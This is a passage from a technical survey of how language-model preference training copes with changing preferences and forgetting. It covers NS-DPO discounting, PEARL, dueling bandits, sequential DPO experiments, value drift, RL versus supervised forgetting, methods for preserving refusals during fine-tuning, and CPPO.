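In pair $i$, from step $t_i$, the judge preferred $A_i$ to $B_i$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of each pair. Pairs from the latest step have weight 1, pairs from one step earlier have weight $\gamma$, and pairs from two steps earlier have weight $\gamma^2$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, all the weights approach 1.

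The remaining step is the substitution that produced DPO, with the policy's score $s_\theta$ taking the place of the present reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}} = -\sum_{i} \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i,A_i) - s_\theta(x_i,B_i)\big)$$

An existing training program needs only a date for each pair and one extra multiplication.

NS-DPO does not learn how preferences moved, so it cannot project a trend forward. If preferences keep moving in one direction, the model will lag behind them. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 steps of data, the weighted average age of the preference pairs is about 18 steps.

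### A preference that reverses halfway

Take one comparison of the same two answers at each of 100 steps, so that $T = 101$. The judges make no mistakes, preferring $A$ in the first 50 steps and $B$ in the last 50. With equal weights the two answers tie. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the oldest comparison has a weight of only 0.006, and the last 50 hold this share of the total:

$$\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{49}\gamma^k}{\sum_{k=0}^{99}\gamma^k} = \frac{1}{1+\gamma^{50}} \approx 0.93$$

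The best-fitting reward gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two halves' weights, $50\ln(1/0.95) \approx 2.56$ in favour of $B$. The result depends heavily on how long ago the reversal happened:

| Comparisons since the reversal | Newer preference's share, equal weights | Reward gap | Newer preference's share, $\gamma = 0.95$ | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 0 | 93% | 2.56 |
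| 20 | 20% | −1.39 | 65% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 10% | −2.20 | 40% | −0.39 |

A negative gap means the model still prefers the old answer. At this discount rate, the model needs 14 comparisons after the reversal to prefer the new answer, compared with 51 without discounting. A smaller $\gamma$ would speed up the switch.

Discounting has a cost when nothing has changed and the judgments are noisy. Statisticians measure it by the effective sample size, where $w_i$ is the weight of comparison $i$:

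$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 39$$

An estimate from the 100 discounted comparisons is about as uncertain as one from 39 equally weighted comparisons, so its standard error is about 1.6 times as large as with equal weights. Adding more steps to the record barely reduces this uncertainty, because the effective sample size cannot exceed $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma) = 39$. Collecting more comparisons at each step does reduce it.

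### What the regret bound covers

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, the average reward that the trained policy $\pi_{\tilde\theta}$ loses compared with $\pi_T^*$, the best policy for present preferences:

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T^*}\,r(x,y,T) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\tilde\theta}}\,r(x,y,T)\Big] = \tilde{O}\big(d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. $B_T$ is an upper limit on total drift, the distance the best parameters travel over all the steps. The bound holds with high probability when $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, so more drift requires faster discounting. The developer has to know $B_T$ in advance to set $\gamma$ this way.

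The proof also assumes log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features. The reference model's responses must vary in every direction of those features, because otherwise the data would not be enough to estimate how people value them. The number of pairs at each time step must stay between a fixed positive minimum and a fixed maximum.

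For a given amount of drift, halving the bound takes 16 times as many pairs. When preferences are constant, halving a standard bound takes only four times as many. Each step supplies a limited number of pairs, so a developer can increase $n$ only by waiting, and preferences may keep changing in the meantime. If they changed by a similar amount at every step, $B_T$ would grow in proportion to $n$, and the bound would get worse with more data. The bound improves only when total drift grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, for example when preferences reverse only a few times over a long record. A fine-tuned language model is also not log-linear, so evidence that NS-DPO works on one has to come from experiments.

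### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues simulated preference change so they could control when and how much preferences changed. They spread examples from existing datasets over 100 time steps, labelled the early ones by one standard and the late ones by another, and tested the trained models on the late standard. They trained only a small set of parameters added to Llama 2 7B Chat. They compared NS-DPO with ordinary DPO and with IPO, a variant of DPO that does not rely on Bradley–Terry rewards. They also compared it with tDPO, which is ordinary DPO with the time step written into the prompt.

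One experiment tested gradual change using GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions on global issues and the share of people in different countries who chose each answer. Labels followed American opinion for the first third of the time steps, a changing mixture of the two countries' opinions for the middle third, and German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion for the last third. NS-DPO picked the preferred response in over 60% of test pairs, compared with around 55% for the methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference.

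Another test used prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The labels came from ArmoRM, a reward model that rates several qualities separately, and were based on its helpfulness score in the early steps and its safety score in the late ones. When the change was gradual, NS-DPO was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than DPO. When the change was sudden, NS-DPO's advantage was larger the more recently the change occurred. The printed formula for the gradual change has the two weights reversed, which is probably a misprint.

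For UltraFeedback, a dataset of general prompts with several responses each, Son and colleagues suddenly switched the source of the labels from the reward model PairRM to ArmoRM at step 51, 66 or 81. They also varied the share of training pairs on which the two models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well when that share was 70% or less. With more disagreement and a late change, the difference between them was as much as 20 points in the tests of sudden change.

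The share of outdated labels helps explain this. With a switch at step 51 and 70% disagreement, 35% of the training labels contradict the new standard, so most still agree with it. With a switch at step 81 and complete disagreement, 80% contradict it, and ordinary DPO learns the old standard. NS-DPO stayed above 50% in all the UltraFeedback conditions, but guessing would score 50%.

NS-DPO matched DPO on UltraFeedback in a control experiment where preferences did not change. The training set had 10,000 pairs, and discounting older ones at $\gamma = 0.95$ reduced the effective number to about 3,850, which was evidently enough. Discounting could hurt performance more for a developer with only a few hundred pairs, or with labels from people, which are less consistent than a reward model's.

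Son and colleagues compared NS-DPO with dropping old data, but only in a small synthetic test without a language model. A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent steps, eventually did as well as NS-DPO if its length suited the drift, but it took more training. NS-DPO was less sensitive to the choice of $\gamma$ than the sliding window was to its length, with over 80% accuracy for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97. This is a practical advantage, though the same comparison on Llama would make it more convincing.

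The accuracy scores are also weak evidence of what the models would write. A pair counts as correct when the preferred response has the higher score $s_\theta$, which measures change relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model is 20 times as likely to give the old answer as the new one, and training reduces this to five times. The pair counts as correct, but the model still usually gives the old answer. This could matter here because Son and colleagues prepared the reference model by fine-tuning it on the preferred responses from all periods, without discounting older ones.

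### Dates, discount rates and safety norms

The experiments had exact dates, and in the Helpful and Harmless test of sudden change, Son and colleagues also knew when preferences changed. They calculated $\gamma$ from that moment, so that pairs from around then had roughly 1% of the weight of the newest ones. A developer with real data would not know the moment and would have to estimate $\gamma$, for example by holding back the latest judgments and checking which value predicts them best. Where pairwise choices are stable, as they roughly were on Chatbot Arena in 2024, little or no discounting should work best.

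Many preference datasets record no dates. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri et al., 2025) offers an alternative that does not need them. Distributionally robust training prepares a model for the worst case among a range of possible shifts away from the training data. The developer does not have to know which shift occurred, but guarding against many that did not occur can reduce performance on the one that did.

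A more serious problem with NS-DPO is that it applies the same discount rate to every preference. Suppose that a tenth of a developer's pairs teach the model to refuse help with weapons, and that all of them come from the first ten of 100 steps because nobody saw a reason to collect more. At $\gamma = 0.95$, they would hold only 0.4% of the total weight. The loss would still favour refusal if no later pair contradicted them, but only weakly. Newer pairs that rewarded helpful answers to similar requests could easily outweigh them.

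In Son and colleagues' Helpful and Harmless test, the preferences changed from helpfulness to safety, so discounting the old labels made the model safer. If the preferences had changed from safety to helpfulness, the same method would have discarded the safety preferences, and this would have counted as success when measured by accuracy. To prevent this, a developer could exempt safety pairs from the discount or add a penalty for departing from earlier safe behaviour.

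### Forgetting only what has changed

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) argues that uniform forgetting is wasteful because most changes in preference are partial. A user who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones still cares whether they are accurate. The system leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small separate network to choose among finished responses for each user. It is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one option and learns only that option's result. It therefore sometimes has to try responses whose results are uncertain, or it would never discover that a user's taste had changed.

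The network describes each combination of user and response by a list of 128 features, $g$. A matrix $A^{-1}$ records how uncertain its predictions are in each direction of the feature space. In a standard bandit algorithm of this type, every rating reduces the uncertainty along $g$, and nothing raises it again. PEARL adds some back when the error in predicting a rating is larger than that user's running average:

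$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\, g\,g^{\top}$$

Here $r$ is the actual rating, $\hat r$ the predicted one, and $\eta$ a small constant. The system then tries more responses with similar features and stays as confident as before about unrelated features. If preferences shift in $s$ of $d$ directions, uniform discounting has to add about $d/s$ times as much total uncertainty to achieve the same effect, provided uncertainty was spread fairly evenly beforehand. For five of 128 directions, that is about 25 times as much.

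Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. To simulate drift, they inverted all the ratings of some users, so that a user's favourite response became the worst. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, after they inverted half the users:

| Method of choosing a response | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Always the best available | 0.875 |
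| PEARL | 0.641 |
| PEARL without adding uncertainty back | 0.616 |
| Highest predicted rating, with continued learning | 0.601 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random | 0.542 |
| No learning after the change | 0.541 |

With no drift, PEARL scored 0.681 and choosing the highest predicted rating scored 0.684, so PEARL's extra exploration lowered its score only slightly. The table shows PEARL's lead under drift after ten passes through the same interactions. After one pass, PEARL had no significant lead when half the users had their preferences inverted, and it was slightly behind when a quarter did.

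The test also matches the argument poorly. Only some users changed, but they changed completely, so those who had valued accurate answers now rated them badly. A better test would reverse a preference for length and leave accuracy alone. The network also learned from only the latest 2,000 ratings, so PEARL forgets selectively when estimating uncertainty but still drops old training data uniformly.

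A surprising rating could be a slip rather than a change in preference. PEARL added uncertainty after about 40% of interactions. A version that added it after every rating scored 0.637, almost as well as PEARL, which suggests that most of the benefit came from adding uncertainty in particular directions and little from waiting for a surprising rating.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy compared PEARL with other bandit algorithms, but not with NS-DPO. A similar method for DPO might discount old preference pairs only on subjects where they fail to predict new judgments. Old safety pairs would then keep their weight until newer judgments contradicted them, though a developer might still want to review the contradiction before training on the newer judgments.

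### Guarantees when the learner chooses the comparisons

NS-DPO can only use preference pairs the developer already has. In a dueling bandit problem, by contrast, the learner chooses two of $K$ options in each of $T$ rounds and sees which one wins, so it can repeat a comparison whose result may have changed. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) studies this problem with preferences that change over time. It measures regret against the best option in each round and sums it over all rounds.

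They describe change in two ways. $S$ counts how often the preferences switch, and $V_T$ adds up, over all rounds, the largest change in any option's probability of beating another. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their algorithm's total regret grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{S\,K\,T} \qquad\text{or}\qquad V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$$

and they prove that no algorithm can improve on these rates in general. Son and colleagues prove only an upper bound, so it is unclear whether the slower rate for NS-DPO reflects the method, the difficulty of learning from a fixed dataset, or a loose proof.

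For a fixed amount of drift, regret per round in the second case falls as $T^{-1/3}$, while the NS-DPO bound falls as $n^{-1/4}$. The bandit guarantee also allows more drift, since regret per round still falls towards zero as long as $V_T$ grows more slowly than $T$. This comparison is rough because the two results use different measures of drift and different kinds of regret. Neither result guarantees that a learner will catch up with preferences that keep changing at a constant rate.

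Both also depend on knowing how much change to expect. Saha and Gupta get the $\sqrt{S}$ rate only when the algorithm knows $S$ in advance. Otherwise their bound grows in proportion to $S$, so 16 switches multiply it by 16 instead of 4. A developer training a language model will rarely know such a number, but it can collect new feedback, as a bandit algorithm does. It can have current judges relabel a sample of old comparisons to see which preferences have changed before deciding how much to discount the rest.

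## What sequential preference training does to earlier preferences

NS-DPO trains on old and new preference pairs together. A developer whose model is already in use may prefer to continue training it on the new pairs alone. This takes less computation and doesn't require keeping the old data, but the model may forget earlier preferences.

### Two rounds of DPO in both orders

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct with DPO on one preference and then on another, trying both orders on each of four datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF supplied preference pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two qualities, but many of its harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, so they provide a much stronger training signal. HelpSteer2 supplied pairs for verbosity and coherence, and UltraFeedback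 for instruction following and honesty.

The second round of training replayed no data from the first and had none of the protections that methods such as CPPO and LifeAlign add for sequences of preferences. In HH-RLHF, the two sets shared fewer than 1% of their prompts, and no pair appeared in both with opposite labels. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when a preference is revised, and any loss was damage because both preferences were still wanted.

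During training, the reference model was the model at the start of each round. For scoring, Bhandari and colleagues always used the original Llama model as the reference. The reward margin of a pair is $s_\theta(x,A)-s_\theta(x,B)$, the DPO score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. The original model has a margin of zero on every pair, which counts as 50% accuracy. The table shows what happened to each preference when it came first, and how accurate the final model was when the same preference came second:

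| Preference trained first | Preference trained second | Margin of the first, before and after the second round | Accuracy on the first, before and after | Final accuracy if trained second instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | Helpfulness | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% | 59.7% |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% | 57.8% |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer2) | Coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% | 83.9% |
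| Coherence (HelpSteer2) | Verbosity | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% | 59.8% |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpfulness | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmlessness | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% | 58.7% |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | Honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% | 87.9% |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | Instruction following | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% | 86.0% |

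Measured from a 50% baseline, harmlessness in HH-RLHF kept about two thirds of what the first round had added, and helpfulness kept about one third. The 61.4% and 55.4% figures are not the shares of earlier learning that survived.

The conflict in HH-RLHF was visible before the second round. Training on harmlessness alone lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 38.1%, below the original model, and training on helpfulness lowered accuracy on harmlessness to 41.1%. In UltraFeedback, training on instruction following alone raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%, so the second round mostly continued the first. A developer could check for conflict by measuring accuracy on the second preference after the first round, but this check isn't reliable. In PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training raised accuracy on harmlessness to 73.5%, yet harmlessness training then lowered accuracy on helpfulness by almost ten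 points.

In that last case, the average margin doubled while accuracy fell. A few pairs with very large gains can raise the average even when many others drop below zero. Accuracy is the better measure here because a developer usually wants the preference to hold across most prompts.

On HelpSteer2, accuracy fell in both training orders. The verbosity pairs produced a margin four times as large as the coherence pairs did. The second round of training reduced both margins by a similar amount, which was 7% of the verbosity margin and 22% of the coherence margin.

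### Changes in individual pairs

Bhandari and colleagues also tracked each test pair from one round to the next, measuring the gap between its two responses in average log-probability per token, which adjusts for length. When helpfulness training followed harmlessness training in HH-RLHF, the average gap on the harmlessness pairs shrank by only 0.013. But the gap grew for 47.5% of the pairs, so the small average change mostly reflects gains and losses that cancelled out. If the weakened pairs concerned one kind of dangerous request, the average would not show it.

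In the opposite order, only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs became stronger. The quarter of pairs the model had been most confident about lost 0.093, while the least confident quarter barely changed. Part of this may be a statistical effect, since pairs that the first round happened to push unusually high have further to fall. That effect can't explain the UltraFeedback results, where the most confident quarter gained the most in both orders (0.81 and 1.03).

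On HelpSteer2's verbosity pairs, the reward margin fell after coherence training, but the gap per token grew in 60.9% of the pairs. The preferred response in these pairs is usually the longer one, so adjusting for length could easily change the result. A developer tracking forgetting should therefore choose which measure to use before seeing the results.

To find out why preferences weakened, Bhandari and colleagues compared gradients, the directions in which training changes the parameters. A cosine near −1 would mean that the gradients for the old and new preferences pointed in opposite directions, so every step towards the new preference would undo the old one. The average cosine was between −0.007 and 0.028 in all eight runs, so they suspect indirect drift or a lack of exposure to the old data instead. However, the cosine was also about zero in UltraFeedback, where training on each preference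 clearly helped the other. With 84 million trainable parameters, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, so this test may be too insensitive to rule out a conflict.

All the runs used one model, one random seed and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters (here about 1% of the model's total). Differences of one or two points could be chance, but the contrast between HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback is much larger.

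### When a model's expressed values are set

Training on helpfulness or coherence may not change a model's views on contested subjects. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured those views throughout post-training, the stages after pretraining. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. They defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance.

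Supervised fine-tuning on written answers set most of these values, and did so early. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions rather than to give them opinions. Training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 in the smallest Llama model, mostly within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the datasets, as 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive.

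Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference training: DPO, a variant called SimPO that has no reference model, and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which fits their DPO results better than their SimPO results. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and support for immigration by 0.18, the latter more than Alpaca had. DPO's largest shift on the three topics they tabulate was 0.13.

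The shifts are small partly because the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets mostly differ in style and seldom in stance. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues generated a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When they labelled the supportive responses as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO by 0.15 and PPO not at all. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO's KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

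A developer who revises a guideline on a contested subject would therefore need preference pairs whose responses differ on that subject. More pairs of good general quality would be a poor substitute. But another round of supervised fine-tuning could unintentionally change other values.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained models on one task and measured the average loss on others, including mathematics and two tests of safety. The supervised examples came from a larger Llama model. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, in percentage points:

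| Task trained | Supervised: gain on the task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting from supervised training, but the model then learned less of the new task.

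Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same contrast in a smaller Qwen model and looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best predictor was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before the new training and $\pi$ the model after it. The prompts come only from the new task, so a developer can calculate this without any old data.

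Most of the evidence comes from a small network that learned to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could be fully correct in many ways. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had already learned to classify. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

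Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with $A$ half the time and with $B$ a tenth of the time, and is wrong otherwise. Reinforcement learning can reach full accuracy by removing the wrong answers and keeping the proportions of the other two, which gives $A$ 83% and $B$ 17%. Supervised training on examples that all use $B$ also reaches full accuracy, but it moves the model much further:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0] = \ln\frac{1}{0.6}\approx 0.51 \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \ln\frac{1}{0.1}\approx 2.30$$

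Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the fully correct policy with the smallest divergence from the starting one. The proof measures divergence with the two models in the opposite order from the version that best predicted forgetting, but the proof's version predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit task (93%).

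Supervised training can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues found this when they trained the digit network on the correct labels that required the least change to its outputs.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Both studies attribute the advantage to on-policy data, meaning responses that the current model has just produced. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on science questions. The two that used on-policy data caused little forgetting, even though one of them trained only on correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO used stored responses and caused more forgetting, although SimPO also trained on wrong answers.

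Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and found about the same amount of forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They also tried an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group. Models trained with it learned less but still forgot little in most cases.

Supervised training caused less forgetting when its data were closer to on-policy. Examples the model generated once, before training, still led to severe forgetting. Generating new examples at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting to little or none. This takes less compute than generating them at every step, as reinforcement learning does.

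To explain the effect, Chen and colleagues simulated a policy with two peaks of probability, one for what the model already does and one for its early attempts at the new task. Supervised training pulled probability from the old peak towards the examples, reducing the overlap with the old behaviour by 0.12. Reinforcement learning moved the second peak and left the first almost unchanged. With only one peak, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training, because it had to move the whole peak. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. A guideline that reverses a firmly trained refusal might be such a case, since the model would rarely produce the new answer by itself.

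The evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting is also mixed. Across Chen and colleagues' runs, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. When they trained a small Qwen model on general knowledge, the supervised run with the larger divergence (9.2, compared with 3.0) forgot less. Divergence separates reinforcement learning from supervised training well but is less useful for comparing two supervised runs.

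These tasks had answers that a program could check, and neither study tested a sequence of human preferences. DPO normally learns from stored responses, as SimPO did, so it probably doesn't share the on-policy advantage. RLHF trains a model on its own responses, but the reward model that scores them can be wrong.

### Five tasks in a row

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, on five tasks in succession. The tasks were medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. The table compares the average accuracy on each task just after the model learned it with the average at the end:

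| Model size | Method | Just after learning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Supervised | 57.5% | 35.3% |
| 2 billion | GRPO | 55.9% | 44.3% |
| 4 billion | Supervised | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| 4 billion | GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| 8 billion | Supervised | 62.6% | 42.6% |
| 8 billion | GRPO | 66.1% | 56.6% |

GRPO lost about half as many points as supervised training at every model size. This supports the view that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but contradicts the idea that it is nearly immune. The losses could still be severe, as when the 4-billion-parameter model fell to 15.3% on navigation, below the 20.8% it scored before any training.

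The tests differ in several ways that could explain the larger losses. The earlier studies trained on one new task and mostly checked well-established abilities, which a model has learned from a great deal of text. Luo and colleagues checked skills the model had learned only recently, after training it on up to four further tasks. They also chose datasets from May to October 2025 on which the models did badly at first, because a model may retain a task more easily if its pretraining data included something similar. Using images could also matter. But recent learning can't be the whole explanation, since GRPO also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average on eleven other tests from 59.5% to 53.1%.

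They attribute the forgetting to the fact that the usual KL penalty covers only the current task's prompts. If $\tilde\pi$ is the model after the old task, they prove that its average reward on that task can change by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi,\pi)}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token on the old task's prompts. With rewards from 0 to 1, responses of 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.0002, the change is at most 0.1. Divergence on the new task can stand in for this quantity only when the tasks are similar, which may be why it predicted forgetting better in some experiments than in others.

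Luo and colleagues say that the usual penalty failed to reduce forgetting, but their figures show less forgetting with it. GRPO lost 6.5 points with the penalty at both model sizes tested, compared with about 11 without it. The penalty also made the model learn less, so its effect on final accuracy differed by size, with a rise to 52.2% at 4 billion parameters and a fall to 42.3% at 2 billion.

Their own method, CPO, identifies the parameters that changed most during earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them. It needs no data from those tasks and raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy to 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best of the other reinforcement learning methods. Protecting a random set of parameters instead gave 56.2%.

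### Keeping refusals during ordinary fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even when the data are harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated this as a continual learning problem, with safety training as the first task and the customer's data as the second. They used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, with math word problems, sentiment classification and programming as the customer tasks. In some tests they also mixed harmful examples into the customer's data.

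They tested six methods:

| Method | How it protects the safety training |
|---|---|
| EWC | Penalises changes to parameters that mattered for safety |
| LwF | Keeps the model's internal representations of the customer's prompts close to those of the safe model |
| A-GEM | Corrects a training step when its gradient opposes the gradient on stored safety examples |
| DER | Replays unsafe prompts and matches the safe model's stored outputs |
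| Refresh Learning | Replays refusals, with a brief unlearning step before each update |
| MagMax | Merges the models afterwards, keeping the largest change to each parameter |

All these approaches left the models less likely to comply with harmful requests than standard fine-tuning did, with or without harmful examples in the data. DER (dark experience replay) gave the best results while preserving performance on the customer's task. Its loss is

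$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DER}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{user}}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[\|f_\theta(x)-z\|_2^2\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, $\mathrm{CE}$, on the customer's examples. In the second term, $\mathcal{B}$ is a small store of unsafe prompts, $z$ contains the logits (raw scores) the safe model gave to every possible next token, and $f_\theta(x)$ contains the model's current logits. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

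Alssum and colleagues attribute DER's success to this combination of replay and stored outputs. Replay tests the model on prompts that call for a refusal, whereas LwF uses only the customer's prompts and so has the same weakness as a KL penalty on the current task. The stored logits also carry more information than the text of a refusal, because they record how strongly the safe model favored each word over every alternative, including words that would begin a harmful answer. Refresh Learning replays refusals without the logits, but it also has an unlearning step, so comparing it with DER doesn't isolate the effect of the logits.

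A-GEM corrects an update only when the gradient for the new task opposes the gradient for earlier tasks. If safety weakens through drift roughly perpendicular to the earlier gradient, as Bhandari and colleagues suspect happens to preferences under DPO, such a method would often leave the updates unchanged.

Like other forms of replay, DER retrains the model on old judgments, so a developer whose guidelines change would have to remove the affected prompts or generate new outputs for them.

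### If safety training no longer comes last

Developers usually put safety training near the end so that little later training can disturb it. One argument against continual learning is that every update comes after the last safety training and could disturb it. Two results support this argument. Refusals weaken during harmless fine-tuning, and HH-RLHF harmlessness fell from 67.0% to 61.4%.

Training on harmlessness last gave it no advantage in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments. Final harmlessness accuracy on HH-RLHF was 59.7% when harmlessness came second and 61.4% when it came first. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it was above 95% in either order. These tests scored fixed pairs of responses, so they don't measure how often the models would refuse a real request or resist a determined attacker. Still, the results suggest that how clear a safety preference is in the data can matter more than when the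 model learns it.

Repeating the safety training after every update would make it the most recent training again, but could reduce helpfulness each time. Harmlessness training cut accuracy on helpfulness by about ten points in both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Replaying safety examples within each update, as DER does, seems more promising because the model trains on the new material and the old refusals together.

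The argument is stronger when it concerns testing. A developer can examine a model's final version at length before release, but a model that keeps learning has no final version, so each safety test applies only to the version tested. The developer would need to repeat the tests after each update and check each kind of request separately, since the average result can stay level while refusals of some kinds of request weaken.

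## CPPO and COPR: continual RLHF with penalties for departing from earlier behaviour

CPPO and COPR are early methods for training a model on one set of human preferences after another. They appeared in 2023 and 2024, before most of the experiments on forgetting described so far. Both penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. CPPO adds this penalty to reinforcement learning and needs no old data. COPR does not use reinforcement learning, but it keeps a small share of old examples.

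### What CPPO adds to PPO

CPPO stands for continual proximal policy optimization. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, built it on PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm. In each round of PPO, the model writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the probability of each token. For token $i$, PPO maximises

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}_i = \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

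Here $a_i$ is the token, $s_i$ is the prompt and the text before the token, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that generated the batch. The advantage $A_i$ estimates how much better the result was than the prediction of a second network, the critic. When the advantage is positive, training makes the token more likely, but the objective stops rising once $\rho_i$ reaches $1+\epsilon$. The value used here is $\epsilon = 0.2$, so increasing a token's probability by more than 20% in one round doesn't raise the objective any further.

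CPPO adds a retention penalty that compares the new model with $\pi_{t-1}$, the model at the end of the previous task:

$$L^{\mathrm{KR}}_i = \big(\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i) - \log \pi_{t-1}(a_i\mid s_i)\big)^2$$

The penalty for halving or doubling a token's probability is $(\ln 2)^2 \approx 0.48$. Computing it requires only the probability of the token the model generated, whereas a full KL penalty would require the probability of every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

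The complete objective multiplies the two terms by separate weights for each response $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[\,w_{\mathrm{learn}}(x)\,L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}_i - w_{\mathrm{keep}}(x)\,L^{\mathrm{KR}}_i - c\,L^{\mathrm{VF}}_i\,\big]$$

The last term trains the critic by penalising its squared prediction error, $L^{\mathrm{VF}}_i$, with a fixed weight $c$.

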